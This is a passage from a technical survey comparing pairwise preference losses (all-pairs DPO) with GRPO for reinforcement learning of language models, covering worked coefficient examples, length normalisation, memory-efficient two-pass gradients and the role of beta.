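| (a, c) | −1 | 0.731 |
| (a, d) | −1.5 | 0.818 |
| (b, d) | 0.5 | 0.378 |
| (c, d) | −0.5 | 0.622 |

The policy orders only (b, d) correctly, and that pair has the smallest weight. The average loss is 1.32, compared with 0.69 when all log-ratios are equal, so in this group the policy is worse than the reference.

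Output a is preferred in three pairs, so its coefficient is (0.881 + 0.731 + 0.818)/5, or 0.486. Output d is rejected in three, so its coefficient is −0.364. Output c loses to a and beats d, and the two weights nearly cancel, so its coefficient is −0.022. The coefficient for b is (0.378 − 0.881)/5, or −0.101. The four coefficients sum to zero, apart from rounding.

The coefficient of b is negative even though b is the second-best output. Its reward is above the group mean of 0.425, so GRPO would give it a positive advantage. The pairwise loss pushes b down because the policy has it too far ahead of a, the best output. The comparison with a pulls b down with a weight of 0.881, while the comparison with d lifts it by only 0.378, since b is already ahead of d. Restoring the excluded pair (b, c) would shrink b's coefficient to −0.039, but it would still be negative.

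With these five pairs, b is pushed down whenever its log-ratio is above the midpoint between those of a and d, which is −0.25 here. The midpoint rises with a's log-ratio, so if the other log-ratios stayed the same, b would be pushed up once a's log-ratio passed 1.5. At the start of training, when all log-ratios were equal, b's coefficient would have been zero because b wins one comparison and loses one.

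This can happen only if the ranking has at least three levels. When a checker only marks outputs as correct or incorrect, a correct output is never the rejected member of a pair, so its coefficient is always positive.

### Only differences between log-ratios count

The loss and its coefficients depend only on differences between log-ratios, so adding the same number to all four log-ratios in the example would change neither. In *Beyond Pairs*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a loss that compares each output with all the outputs ranked below it. This loss also depends only on differences, so they can subtract the group's average score from every score for numerical stability without changing the loss.

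As a result, the loss can fall while good outputs become less likely. Suppose a's log-ratio drops from −1 to −2 and d's drops from 0.5 to −3. The difference, a's log-ratio minus d's, rises from −1.5 to 1, and the pair's loss falls from 1.70 to 0.31, even though a, the best output, has become less likely. This can happen even when a's coefficient is positive, because lowering d's probability can also lower the probability of wording and reasoning steps that the two outputs share.

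Leng and colleagues observed such a decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on stored outputs. The log-ratios of preferred outputs fell substantially under all four group losses they tested, including the all-pairs loss. They largely prevented the decline by adding a term that directly rewards a high probability for the preferred outputs.

### Dividing by length

An output's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so it tends to be larger in magnitude for longer outputs. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.01 in two outputs, one with 1,000 tokens and the other with 100. Their log-ratios are 10 and 1. With $\beta=0.1$, this difference in length alone makes the pair weight divided by $\beta$ 0.29 if the longer output is preferred and 0.71 if it is rejected.

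Length normalisation removes this difference by dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens:

$$\bar h_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

The loss then uses $\bar h_i-\bar h_j$ instead of $h_i-h_j$. Both outputs in the example have a normalised log-ratio of 0.01, so their difference is zero. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, justifies the change by saying that the summed version mixes length with quality. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) states that ordinary DPO often favours needlessly long outputs of lower quality.

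Averages per token are much smaller than sums, so $\beta$ has to be larger. *Limite 1B* uses 5, as do Leng and colleagues in their online experiments. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) converts the original $\beta$ to the new scale by multiplying it by a reference length. This length is found by averaging the token counts of the two outputs in each training pair and taking the median over all pairs. With a reference length of 400 tokens, a $\beta$ of 0.05 would become 20. The two versions then agree exactly for a pair whose outputs both have 400 tokens, and they diverge as the lengths move away from 400.

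Normalisation also changes the gradient, because the coefficient of output $i$ now multiplies the gradient of $\bar h_i$, which contains a factor of $1/|y_i|$. If the preferred output in a pair has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 1,000, the gradient of each token's log-probability gets a weight ten times as large in magnitude in the preferred output as in the rejected one. The coefficients on the normalised log-ratios still sum to zero, but they generally don't after each is divided by the length of its output.

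*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), which gives some tokens more weight than others, tested normalisation as a variant and found significantly lower scores on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The paper argues that the normalised loss maximises the average reward per token to the detriment of the total. It adds that normalisation effectively reduces $\beta$, so a comparison is fair only if the trainer readjusts $\beta$. Liu and colleagues keep the summed log-probabilities and argue that these discourage excessive length without a separate penalty, which is the opposite of the usual argument for normalisation. The effect of the summed form probably depends on whether the preferred outputs in the training data are longer or shorter than the rejected ones.

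### Long incorrect outputs in AMIR-GRPO

Yari and Koto argue that the pairwise loss in AMIR-GRPO corrects another length problem, in which GRPO's averaging over tokens dilutes the penalty for a long incorrect output. They reason that a low-reward output receives a stronger penalty because it is the rejected member of several pairs.

The formula only partly supports this. The pairwise term can strengthen the total penalty on an incorrect output, but AMIR-GRPO computes this term from length-normalised log-probabilities, so it has the same factor of $1/|y_i|$ as GRPO. Each token of a long rejected output therefore still gets a smaller weight in the gradient than each token of a short one with the same coefficient.

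The measured differences in length are small. Yari and Koto sampled 16 outputs per question after training and averaged the lengths of the incorrect ones. For a 3-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, the average was 747.7 tokens with GRPO and 738.9 with AMIR-GRPO. For a 7-billion-parameter model on the AMC 2023 problems, the averages were 781.4 and 759.4. These are reductions of 1.2% and 2.8%, each measured with one model on one benchmark. The two methods also get different questions wrong, which alone could change the average length by a few tokens.

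During training, the pairwise term shortened the outputs of the 3-billion-parameter model and lengthened those of the 7-billion-parameter model. Yari and Koto interpret this as adaptive control that shortens outputs where their length reflects errors and preserves length where the reasoning requires it. The results fit that interpretation but do not rule out simpler explanations, such as differences in the models' initial output lengths.

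### Computing the gradient for a whole group

Once the log-ratios are known, computing the pair weights for a group of 64 outputs takes at most 2,016 evaluations of the logistic function, which is negligible compared with running a model with billions of parameters over 64 long texts. Liu and colleagues avoid listing the pairs, so their loss takes time proportional to the number of outputs, but this saves little of the total computation.

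The most demanding step is backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to find the gradient. It needs the activations, the intermediate values that the network produced while reading the text. Long outputs produce many activations, and the all-pairs loss makes storing them harder. Each output's coefficient depends on the log-probabilities of others, so a direct implementation must keep that output's activations until it has processed the rest.

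Leng and colleagues compare three ways of computing the same all-pairs loss. The group-coupled version runs the model over the whole group, computes the loss and backpropagates once. It processes each output only once but has to hold the activations of all of them in memory. The pair-expanding version turns the group into separate DPO examples and works through them one at a time. It never holds the activations of more than two outputs, but it processes each output again for every pair that includes it.

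Their own method, the two-pass version, avoids both problems. It works as follows:

1. The model reads every output without storing activations, which yields the current log-probabilities.
2. The trainer subtracts the reference log-probabilities, multiplies by $\beta$ and calculates one coefficient per output.
3. The trainer fixes these coefficients as constants.
4. The model reads the outputs again, one at a time if necessary. For each, the trainer backpropagates the log-probability multiplied by the coefficient, adds the result to the running gradient and discards the activations.
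5. After the last output, the trainer updates the parameters.

In the worked example, the second pass would minimise

$$-0.486\log\pi_\theta(a)+0.101\log\pi_\theta(b)+0.022\log\pi_\theta(c)+0.364\log\pi_\theta(d)$$

with the prompt omitted. Each term involves only one output, so the trainer can process the four separately.

Compute requirements are easiest to compare for a balanced group, which has $G/2$ correct and $G/2$ incorrect outputs and therefore $G^2/4$ pairs. In the table, $C(T)$ is the compute for one forward and backward pass over an output of $T$ tokens.

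| Version | Time per group | Outputs whose activations must be in memory together |
|---|---|---|
| Group-coupled | $O(G\,C(T)+G^2)$ | All $G$ |
| Pair-expanding | $O(G^2\,C(T))$ | Two |
| Two-pass | $O(G\,C(T)+G^2)$ | One |

For a group of 16 outputs, half of them correct, the pair-expanding version has 64 pairs and runs 128 outputs forwards and backwards, eight times per output. The group-coupled version runs each output forwards and backwards once, for 16 runs. The two-pass version does the same and adds 16 forward-only runs. The $G^2$ term in its running time is the arithmetic on pairs, which takes little compute. Balanced groups are the worst case for pair expansion. With one correct output among 16, there are 15 pairs and 30 runs.

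Leng and colleagues measured time and memory on a single 80-gigabyte GPU with models of 4 and 7 billion parameters. The group-coupled version's memory overhead grew rapidly with group size, and this version often ran out of memory with large groups or long outputs. Pair expansion kept memory use fairly stable but was much slower. The two-pass version used little memory, and the amount barely changed with group size. Its extra pass made it modestly slower than the group-coupled version. In their main experiments, with up to 16 outputs per group, the group-coupled version did not fit in memory.

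Smaller training runs may not need this technique. Yari and Koto trained small adapter matrices instead of all the model's parameters, with groups of eight and sequences of at most 2,048 tokens. Adding the pairwise term to GRPO raised peak memory by 3.0 GiB for the 4- and 7-billion-parameter models and by 4.9 GiB for the 3-billion-parameter model. They report average time overheads of 9.1% for the 4-billion-parameter model, 11.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 37.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

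Researchers had used the same idea in other fields. In 2006, Burges and colleagues sped up RankNet by computing all the scores for a query, then computing one coefficient per document, and then backpropagating once per document. Training became 5.1 times faster for a one-layer network and 8.0 times for a two-layer network. With between 4,000 and 512,000 documents per query, training time grew roughly as the number of documents to the power 1.2, down from 1.9.

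The memory saving has a precedent in contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related texts similar vectors and unrelated texts different ones. *Scaling Deep Contrastive Learning Batch Size under Memory Limited Setup* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) computes all the vectors without storing activations, saves the gradient of the loss with respect to each vector, and then processes the texts again in small batches. This took about 20% more time and let one consumer graphics card match results that had originally required eight professional ones. The all-pairs loss stores even less between passes, because each output has a single number instead of a vector.

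### Why the two-pass gradient is exact only at the current parameters

The two-pass gradient equals the gradient of the all-pairs loss at the parameters used for the first pass. This follows from the chain rule, which multiplies the sensitivity of the loss to each log-ratio by the gradient of that log-ratio. The first pass computes the sensitivities, and the second computes the log-ratio gradients.

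The substitute objective is still a different function from the all-pairs loss. In the worked example, its value is 0.77 when written with log-ratios, while the all-pairs loss is 1.32. It is also linear in the log-ratios, so it would keep pushing a up and d down with the same strength however far apart the outputs get, whereas the weights in the all-pairs loss shrink as the order improves.

Suppose one update changes the log-ratios of a, b, c and d to −0.5, 0.9, 0 and 0.2. The correct coefficient of a then changes from 0.486 to 0.419, and that of d from −0.364 to −0.310. A second update with the old coefficients would weight both outputs too heavily. Leng and colleagues therefore repeat the first pass before every update, which prevents these errors from accumulating. A trainer can reuse one batch of outputs for several updates but has to recalculate the coefficients each time.

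Standard optimisers such as AdamW use only the gradient, so they behave the same with the substitute objective as with the original loss. An optimiser that also uses curvature could behave differently, because the substitute objective leaves out the curvature that comes from the changing pair weights.

Leng and colleagues compared the two-pass and group-coupled gradients on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, using random tokens, four group losses and groups of two, four and eight. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was above 0.98 in most settings and 0.96 in the worst. They attribute the remaining difference to 16-bit arithmetic and the order of the calculations. After ten AdamW steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the root-mean-square difference between the two versions' parameter changes was about $3\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-6}$. This difference grew slightly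 with group size for three of the four losses, including the all-pairs loss. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, it was less than a tenth as large and almost the same for all group sizes.

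## What group-relative training already does with comparisons

Yari and Koto object that GRPO reduces a group's comparisons to $G$ numbers. The same objection would apply to the all-pairs loss, because its gradient also depends on only one coefficient per output. The two methods must therefore differ in how they compute their $G$ numbers.

### Advantages as averages of reward gaps

Take one output and add up its reward gaps to all outputs in the group, including the gap of zero to itself:

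$$\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_i-R_j)=G\,R_i-\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j=G\,(R_i-\bar R)$$

Here $\bar R$ is the group's mean reward. Dividing by $G$ gives the output's reward minus the mean, which is the advantage in Dr. GRPO. A mean-centred advantage is therefore an average of pairwise comparisons. In the group with rewards 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2, output a leads the others by 0.4, 0.7 and 1.2. These gaps sum to 2.3, and dividing by 4 gives 0.575, which equals 1.0 minus the mean of 0.425. The other three advantages are 0.175, −0.125 and −0.625.

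The same is true of the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, express it through the squared reward gaps. With each pair counted once, their formula becomes

$$\operatorname{std}=\frac{1}{G}\Big(\sum_{i<j}(R_i-R_j)^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

The six squared gaps in the example add up to 3.07, so the standard deviation is √3.07 / 4 ≈ 0.438. The GRPO advantages are 1.31, 0.40, −0.29 and −1.43.

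These four advantages preserve the ranking of the outputs and the relative sizes of all six reward gaps, because the difference between any two advantages is their reward gap divided by 0.438. They lose only the average reward and the overall scale, which the all-pairs loss doesn't use except when a reward margin decides which pairs to keep.

The gradient can also be written in pairs. With $g_i$ for the gradient of output $i$'s log-probability,

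$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(R_i-\bar R)\,g_i=\frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{i<j}(R_i-R_j)(g_i-g_j)$$

Each pair contributes the difference between its two gradients, as in DPO. The weight on that difference is the reward gap, whereas DPO uses $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta(h_i-h_j))$.

The pairwise form also holds for the exact policy gradient. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) proves that, for two outputs sampled independently from the policy,

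$$\nabla_\theta J=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(R_i-R_j)(g_i-g_j)\big]$$

Multiplying out the brackets shows why. The terms $R_ig_i$ and $R_jg_j$ each average to the policy gradient, and the cross terms average to zero because $g$ has mean zero. Averaging this expression over all pairs in a group gives a U-statistic, the form in which *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses GRPO's gradient.

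### An early pairwise policy gradient

Pairwise policy gradients for language models are older than GRPO. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) starts from the policy gradient with the expected reward as its baseline. Because the expected reward is an average over a second output, subtracting it turns each reward into a difference between two rewards, averaged over that second output. The paper's algorithm, P3O, samples two outputs per prompt, weights the difference of their gradients by the reward gap, and adds clipping and a penalty for moving away from the original model.

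A mismatch between PPO and reward models motivated P3O. Adding a constant to all rewards for one prompt doesn't change the preferences a Bradley-Terry reward model predicts, but it can change PPO's updates, because PPO's value network has to learn the new reward level. The constant doesn't affect P3O or DPO, and it doesn't affect GRPO because GRPO subtracts the group mean.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues noted that DPO's gradient has a similar direction to P3O's but a different weight. They also trained models with both methods, using a version of DPO in which a reward model labels fresh pairs. In summarisation, DPO learned faster, but at the same reward its KL divergence from the original model was 25% higher than P3O's. On dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, the reward model preferred DPO's answers to P3O's 49.5% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred them 45.4% of the time. This suggests that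 weighting by the reward gap can work at least as well as the logistic weight. The evidence is limited, however, because P3O also clips its updates and the models had at most 6 billion parameters.

### Wins minus losses

At the first step from the reference policy, all log-ratios are zero and every pair has the weight $\beta/2$. The coefficients of the all-pairs loss then reduce to a count:

$$c_i=\frac{\beta}{2|S|}\,(\text{wins}_i-\text{losses}_i)$$

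A win is a pair in which output $i$ is preferred, and a loss is one in which it is rejected. The table compares this count with the mean-centred rewards.

| Output | Reward minus group mean | Wins minus losses, all six pairs | Wins minus losses, margin of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.575 | 3 | 3 |
| b | 0.175 | 1 | 0 |
| c | −0.125 | −1 | 0 |
| d | −0.625 | −3 | −3 |

At this point the pairwise loss uses less of the reward information than GRPO does. It uses the fact that a scores higher than d, but not that the gap is three times as large as the one between a and b. With the margin, it also treats b and c alike. Discarding this information can help when the distances between rewards are unreliable, which is the reasoning behind rank-based advantages such as those of GPRS.

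GRPO produces the same counts when applied to pairs. Vojnovic and Yun show that in a group of two, the output with the higher reward always has an advantage of 1 and the other −1, because the standard deviation is half the gap between the rewards. The pairs (a, b) and (a, d) therefore get the same advantages, even though their gaps are 0.4 and 1.2. Splitting the group of four into its six pairs, applying GRPO to each and adding up the advantages gives totals of 3, 1, −1 and −3. The first step of the all-pairs loss is therefore the same, up to scale, as applying GRPO to every pair separately.

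The group size changes what GRPO optimises. Vojnovic and Yun find that, without ties, groups of two favour a policy whose outputs are more likely to beat those of the old policy. As groups become very large, the objective approaches the gain in expected reward divided by the standard deviation of the reward. Suppose the new policy's outputs beat the old policy's by 0.1 in 60% of comparisons and lose by 1 in the other 40%. GRPO would favour the new policy with groups of two, because its outputs win more often, but the old policy with very large groups, because the new policy's average reward is 0.34 lower.

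When correct outputs receive a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, win-loss counts and reward gaps agree exactly. If $k$ of the $G$ outputs in a group are correct, each correct output beats the $G-k$ incorrect ones, and each incorrect output loses to the $k$ correct ones. Wins minus losses are therefore $G-k$ for a correct output and $-k$ for an incorrect one, which is $G$ times their mean-centred rewards. With two correct outputs in a group of eight, the counts are 6 and −2, the mean-centred rewards are 0.75 and −0.25, and the GRPO advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. In all three cases, the value for a correct output is three times as large as the value for an incorrect one, with the opposite sign.

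When a checker supplies the rewards, the all-pairs loss therefore initially pushes the model in the same direction as GRPO for that group. Adding it to GRPO changes only the size of the push, and so how much each prompt counts. This holds if both methods treat output length the same way, either dividing each output's log-probability by its length or leaving it as a sum. The match is not exact for AMIR-GRPO itself, because it combines correctness with format and confidence, so its rewards usually have more than two levels.

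### GRPO as a contrast between correct and incorrect outputs

With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's gradient before clipping takes a compact form. If $\bar g^+$ is the average gradient of the correct outputs and $\bar g^-$ that of the incorrect ones, it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar g^+-\bar g^-\big)$$

For two correct outputs in eight, the factor is 0.433. Several papers have derived versions of this formula and drawn different conclusions from it.

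*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that GRPO is "secretly DPO". The paper calls a loss contrastive if its gradient raises the probabilities of tokens in good outputs and lowers those of tokens in bad ones, weighted by whatever coefficients the loss prescribes. GRPO and DPO both fit this definition, but it is broad, because nearly everything that distinguishes one such loss from another can be put into the coefficients.

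A more specific argument is that subtracting the gradient of incorrect outputs from that of correct outputs reduces noise. Both kinds of output come from the same model and prompt, so their gradients should share some random variation, which the subtraction partly removes. If the correlation between the two gradients is $\rho$, subtracting the best multiple of the incorrect gradient leaves $1-\rho^2$ of the correct gradient's variance. A correlation of 0.6 would leave 64%.

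GRPO always subtracts the full gradient from incorrect outputs, which may not be the best multiple. If the gradients from correct and incorrect outputs have the same variance, subtracting lowers the variance only when their correlation is above 0.5. Comparing variance alone somewhat understates the benefit, because the two gradients point in opposite directions on average, so subtracting also strengthens the signal.

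On this view, the group mainly supplies contrasts, and Wu, Ma and colleagues conclude that two outputs per prompt may be enough. They cite experiments in which GRPO outperformed methods with more accurate baselines, including RLOO, which compares each output with the average of the others. But *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) confirms that using the average of the others instead of the group mean only rescales the gradient. RLOO and GRPO therefore contain the same contrast, and any difference between their results needs another explanation, such as the division by the standard deviation.

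Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, write the objective as an explicit sum over all pairs of a correct and an incorrect output. Every pair in a group has the same weight, the standard deviation divided by the number of pairs. In the group of eight, that is 0.433/12, or 0.036. Their version clips each output's probability ratio separately. Once a correct output's ratio exceeds the upper limit, its upward push disappears from all of its pairs.

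The abstract of the same paper says that GRPO overlooks the contrast between correct and incorrect solutions. This is consistent with the derivation, because the gradient compares the outputs but the model computes each output's probability from the prompt alone. Li and colleagues add incorrect solutions to the prompt when they evaluate a correct one, and correct solutions when they evaluate an incorrect one, which raised accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points. A pairwise loss on the original outputs would not give the model this context, because it too uses probabilities conditioned only on the prompt.

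*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey et al., 2026) states a theorem that, for right-or-wrong rewards without clipping, the gradients of GRPO and DPO are both sums of the same pairwise differences, $g^+-g^-$, with positive weights. GRPO weights all pairs in a group equally, while DPO's weight depends on how far the policy has already separated the pair.

The theorem doesn't guarantee the paper's conclusion that DPO preserves GRPO's direction of optimisation, because different positive weights on the same vectors can produce sums that point in opposite directions. For example, if a model has a single parameter and two pairs have gradient differences of 1 and −3, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total of −1, so the parameter decreases, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.6, so it increases.

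The paper's results also show that methods sharing a set of pairwise gradients can perform differently. The experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter model to plan and call tools over several turns. The table compares Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for such tasks, with DPO on complete runs.

| Benchmark | Flow-GRPO | DPO on complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle (search questions) | 69.6% | 61.6% |
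| 2Wiki (search questions) | 77.2% | 61.5% |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 33.1% | 21.3% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 40.0% | 30.0% |

The DPO version kept only the best and worst of four runs and also scored them on length and number of tool calls, so the logistic weight may not have caused the gap. The method overtook Flow-GRPO on all four benchmarks only after Truong and colleagues added comparisons between intermediate steps and gave difficult pairs extra weight.

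### A squared pairwise loss that leads to the same update

In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive the mean-centred update from a pairwise loss. The result covers REINFORCE with the group mean as its baseline, which is GRPO without clipping or division by the standard deviation. It applies to any rewards, not only right-or-wrong ones.

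The derivation begins with an objective much like the one behind DPO, expected reward minus $\beta$ times a KL divergence. The divergence is measured from the current policy $\pi_t$, so the reference moves with every update. As in DPO, comparing two outputs cancels the constant that rescales the optimal policy's probabilities. What remains is a condition that every pair must meet at the optimum:

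$$R_i-\beta h_i=R_j-\beta h_j,\qquad h_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_i\mid x)}$$

The log-ratios of two outputs should differ by their reward gap divided by $\beta$. With $\beta=1$, the log-ratio of output a should exceed that of b by 0.4 and that of d by 1.2.

The next step turns the condition into a loss by squaring each pair's deviation from it:

$$L=\frac{1}{G^2(1+\beta)^2}\sum_{i<j}\big[(R_i-R_j)-\beta(h_i-h_j)\big]^2$$

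With unlimited samples that cover the possible outputs well enough, only the optimal policy minimises this loss. The final step takes a single gradient step from the current policy. All log-ratios are zero there, so only the reward gap remains in each bracket, and a pair's contribution to the gradient is proportional to $(R_i-R_j)(g_i-g_j)$. Adding up the pairs with the reward-gap identity gives the update

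$$\frac{2\beta}{(1+\beta)^2}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(R_i-\bar R)\,g_i$$

This is the mean-centred policy gradient multiplied by a constant, which is 0.17 at $\beta=0.1$, rises to 0.5 at $\beta=1$ and falls back to 0.17 at $\beta=10$. Yao and colleagues describe a larger $\beta$ as equivalent to a smaller learning rate, but this is true only when $\beta$ is above 1.

The derivation does not require the outputs to come from the current policy, so the update is a meaningful step even on stored outputs or those of another model. However, repeating it on such data can lead to a poor policy, as Yao and colleagues show with an example of a choice between three actions.

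Suppose three actions have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and make up 30%, 60% and 10% of a fixed dataset. The mean reward is 0.58. Multiplying each action's share by its reward's difference from the mean gives pushes of −0.174, 0.132 and 0.042. The second action gets the largest upward push because it is the most common in the data. If the policy has one adjustable score per action, these pushes stay the same at every step, and the second action's probability approaches 1 even though the third action has a higher reward.

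Fully minimising the squared loss against a fixed reference would avoid this outcome. With a uniform starting policy and $\beta=0.1$, the optimum gives the third action a probability of 88% and the second 12%. Training reaches this point because the loss's pushes shrink as the log-ratios approach their targets. Repeated single steps reset the log-ratios to zero each time, so the pushes never shrink. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the size of updates and choosing the training data actively. They argue that in GRPO, clipping, which limits updates, matters much more than the correction for outputs generated by an older policy.

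### How the logistic loss departs from GRPO

After the first step away from a fixed reference, the pair weights in the logistic loss begin to differ. In the group of four, a and b are marked correct and c and d incorrect, so GRPO's advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If the log-ratios have moved to −1, 1, 0 and 0.5, as in the earlier worked example, the all-pairs loss with $\beta=1$ has the coefficients 0.387, 0.162, −0.250 and −0.299. It pushes a up more than twice as strongly as b, because a's log-ratio is below those of both incorrect outputs and b's is above them. GRPO pushes both correct outputs up equally, except when clipping stops the push on some of their tokens.

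How much this matters depends on how far the log-ratios spread during training. Li and colleagues measured them in two small models after 2,500 to 3,000 training steps. Correct outputs had higher log-ratios than incorrect ones by an average of 0.27 in Qwen3-4B and 0.56 in Phi-4-mini. With $\beta=1$, pairs separated by these amounts would have weights of 0.43 and 0.36, compared with 0.5 at the start. With $\beta=0.1$, the logistic factor would still be about 0.49 for both, so a typical pair would count almost as much as at the first step. Individual pairs can differ by much more than these averages, and adding a pairwise loss would widen the separation.

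Training can depend on the current policy without using a pairwise loss. In the squared loss of Yao and colleagues, the bracket for each pair is the difference between the two outputs' values of $R_i-\beta h_i$, so the reward-gap identity applies at every step, not just the first. Minimising this loss is the same as mean-centred training after subtracting $\beta$ times each output's log-ratio from its reward. With the original four rewards, the log-ratios above and $\beta=1$, the adjusted rewards are 2, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.7. Their mean is 0.3, so b gets an advantage of −0.7 even though it has the second-highest original reward. The logistic loss also pushes b down here.

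The logistic weights cannot be reduced to such a mean, because an output's coefficient depends on its separate distances to each of its opponents. An opponent that it already leads by a wide margin adds little to the coefficient. The squared loss also has a target distance for every pair and pulls two outputs back together if they move too far apart, while the logistic loss always pushes the preferred output further ahead, with a push that weakens as the lead grows.

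Unequal pair weights can also come from the rewards. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as judge and a small labelled dataset to turn each score into a range that should contain the true reward with a chosen probability. The advantage averages the gaps between the midpoints of these ranges, with less weight on pairs whose ranges are wide. If every range shrinks to a point, the method becomes Dr. GRPO.

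In one illustration, three outputs have reward ranges with midpoints of 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43, and the first range is by far the widest. Subtracting the mean of the midpoints gives the second output an advantage of −0.007. But its comparison with the first output is uncertain and has a weight of only 0.72, while its comparison with the third has a weight of 0.94. With these weights, the second output, whose true reward is the highest of the three, has a positive advantage of 0.002. On reasoning benchmarks, the method's average accuracy was 5.2% higher in relative terms than that of the best competing method on tasks like those in training, and 7.0% higher on other tasks. The method keeps GRPO's form of update and needs no logistic loss, so pairwise weighting can benefit GRPO even without DPO.

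### The same pair in two groups

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) calls GRPO "provably different" from DPO, whereas the results so far stress what GRPO and pairwise losses have in common. The paper presents a procedure that reduces training objectives to a standard form and treats two objectives as equivalent if their forms match. Ten of 33 methods, including DPO itself, share DPO's form. GRPO has no standard form because the procedure allows a pair's weight to depend only on the prompt, and in GRPO the weight depends on the rest of the group.

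The counterexample uses the same four rewards as the example here. In a group that contains only a and b, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the advantages are 1 and −1, a difference of 2.0. Adding c and d to the group raises the standard deviation to 0.438 and changes the advantages of a and b to 1.31 and 0.40, a difference of 0.91. Gaikwad rounds the standard deviation to 0.45 and gets 0.89.

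The reward gap between a and b is 0.4 in both groups, and only the divisor changes. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would give a difference of 0.4 in both. RLOO, which Gaikwad also lists as dependent on the group, gives 0.8 in the group of two and 0.53 in the group of four. RLOO's difference depends on the number of outputs but not on the other outputs' rewards, so it would stay constant with a fixed group size.

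Gaikwad argues that the change in GRPO does more than rescale the gradient, because it alters the relative importance of different pairs. That is correct for pairs from different groups. Within one group, dividing by the standard deviation scales all gaps by the same factor, so the gap between a and b remains 4/7 of the gap between a and c whatever other outputs are present.

An output's coefficient in the all-pairs loss also depends on the group. At the first step with $\beta=1$, b has a coefficient of −0.5 when it is paired only with a, and 0.083 when all six pairs count. Its GRPO advantage also changes sign, from −1 to 0.40. In DPO, the score difference that enters the logistic function for a given pair depends only on the two outputs' log-ratios, so it does not change with the rest of the group.

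The disagreement is largely about definitions. Gaikwad compares objectives and counts two as equivalent if they lead to the same preferences between outputs, even when their gradients differ. Truong and colleagues compare gradients and treat the weights as secondary. With right-or-wrong rewards, each group's gradient at the first step points in the same direction under GRPO and the all-pairs loss. The two methods differ in how much weight they give each group and, once the policy has moved, in how they divide the gradient among outputs with the same reward.

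Methods that start with the same update can also end at different policies. DPO's derivation targets a policy that multiplies the reference probabilities by an exponential function of the reward. Vojnovic and Yun analysed GRPO's stationary policies when clipping has no effect, and found that the multiplier grows with an output's expected advantage but is not exponential in its reward. The difference comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation and from its penalty term, which at a stationary policy behaves like a KL divergence with the two policies swapped. Using an ordinary KL penalty and removing the division restores the exponential form.

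## Scaling the comparison with beta and tau

With right-or-wrong rewards, the all-pairs loss first updates the policy in the same direction as GRPO, then diverges from it as the policy changes. The speed of this divergence depends mainly on $\beta$, the factor that multiplies log-ratios inside the logistic function. Papers often call $\beta$ a temperature, but they also use that word for two other settings.

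### Three kinds of temperature

The sampling temperature affects how the model generates outputs, but it doesn't appear in the formula for the pair weights. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the sampling procedure divides these scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. If only two tokens are possible and have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. A higher sampling temperature therefore gives a more varied group. At a very low one, the outputs resemble each other, so in more groups all the outputs have equal rewards and yield no pairs.

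The second setting, $\beta$, acts during the update. It divides the reward in DPO's formula for the optimal policy, as a temperature would, but it multiplies the log-ratios in the loss. A larger $\beta$ therefore makes the pairs' weights less equal. Yari and Koto call it a temperature in the loss too, although raising an ordinary temperature would make the weights more equal.

Other methods use $\tau$, which divides a difference before it enters a logistic function or softmax. A larger $\tau$ makes the weights more equal. Inside the logistic function, a $\beta$ of 5 has the same effect as a $\tau$ of 0.2.

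The name `beta` can also cause confusion in code. In the *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library, the `beta` setting for GRPO is the strength of the KL penalty. Setting it to zero, as the recipe for one GRPO variant does, only switches off that penalty, whereas setting $\beta$ to zero in a pairwise loss would remove the gradient.

### The limits of beta

Let $d=h_i-h_j$ be the preferred output's log-ratio minus the rejected output's. The pair's weight is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta d)$. The leading $\beta$ scales all pairs equally, and $\sigma(-\beta d)$ sets their relative importance.

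When $\beta d$ is close to zero, the logistic factor is approximately

$$\sigma(-\beta d)\approx\tfrac12-\tfrac{\beta d}{4}$$

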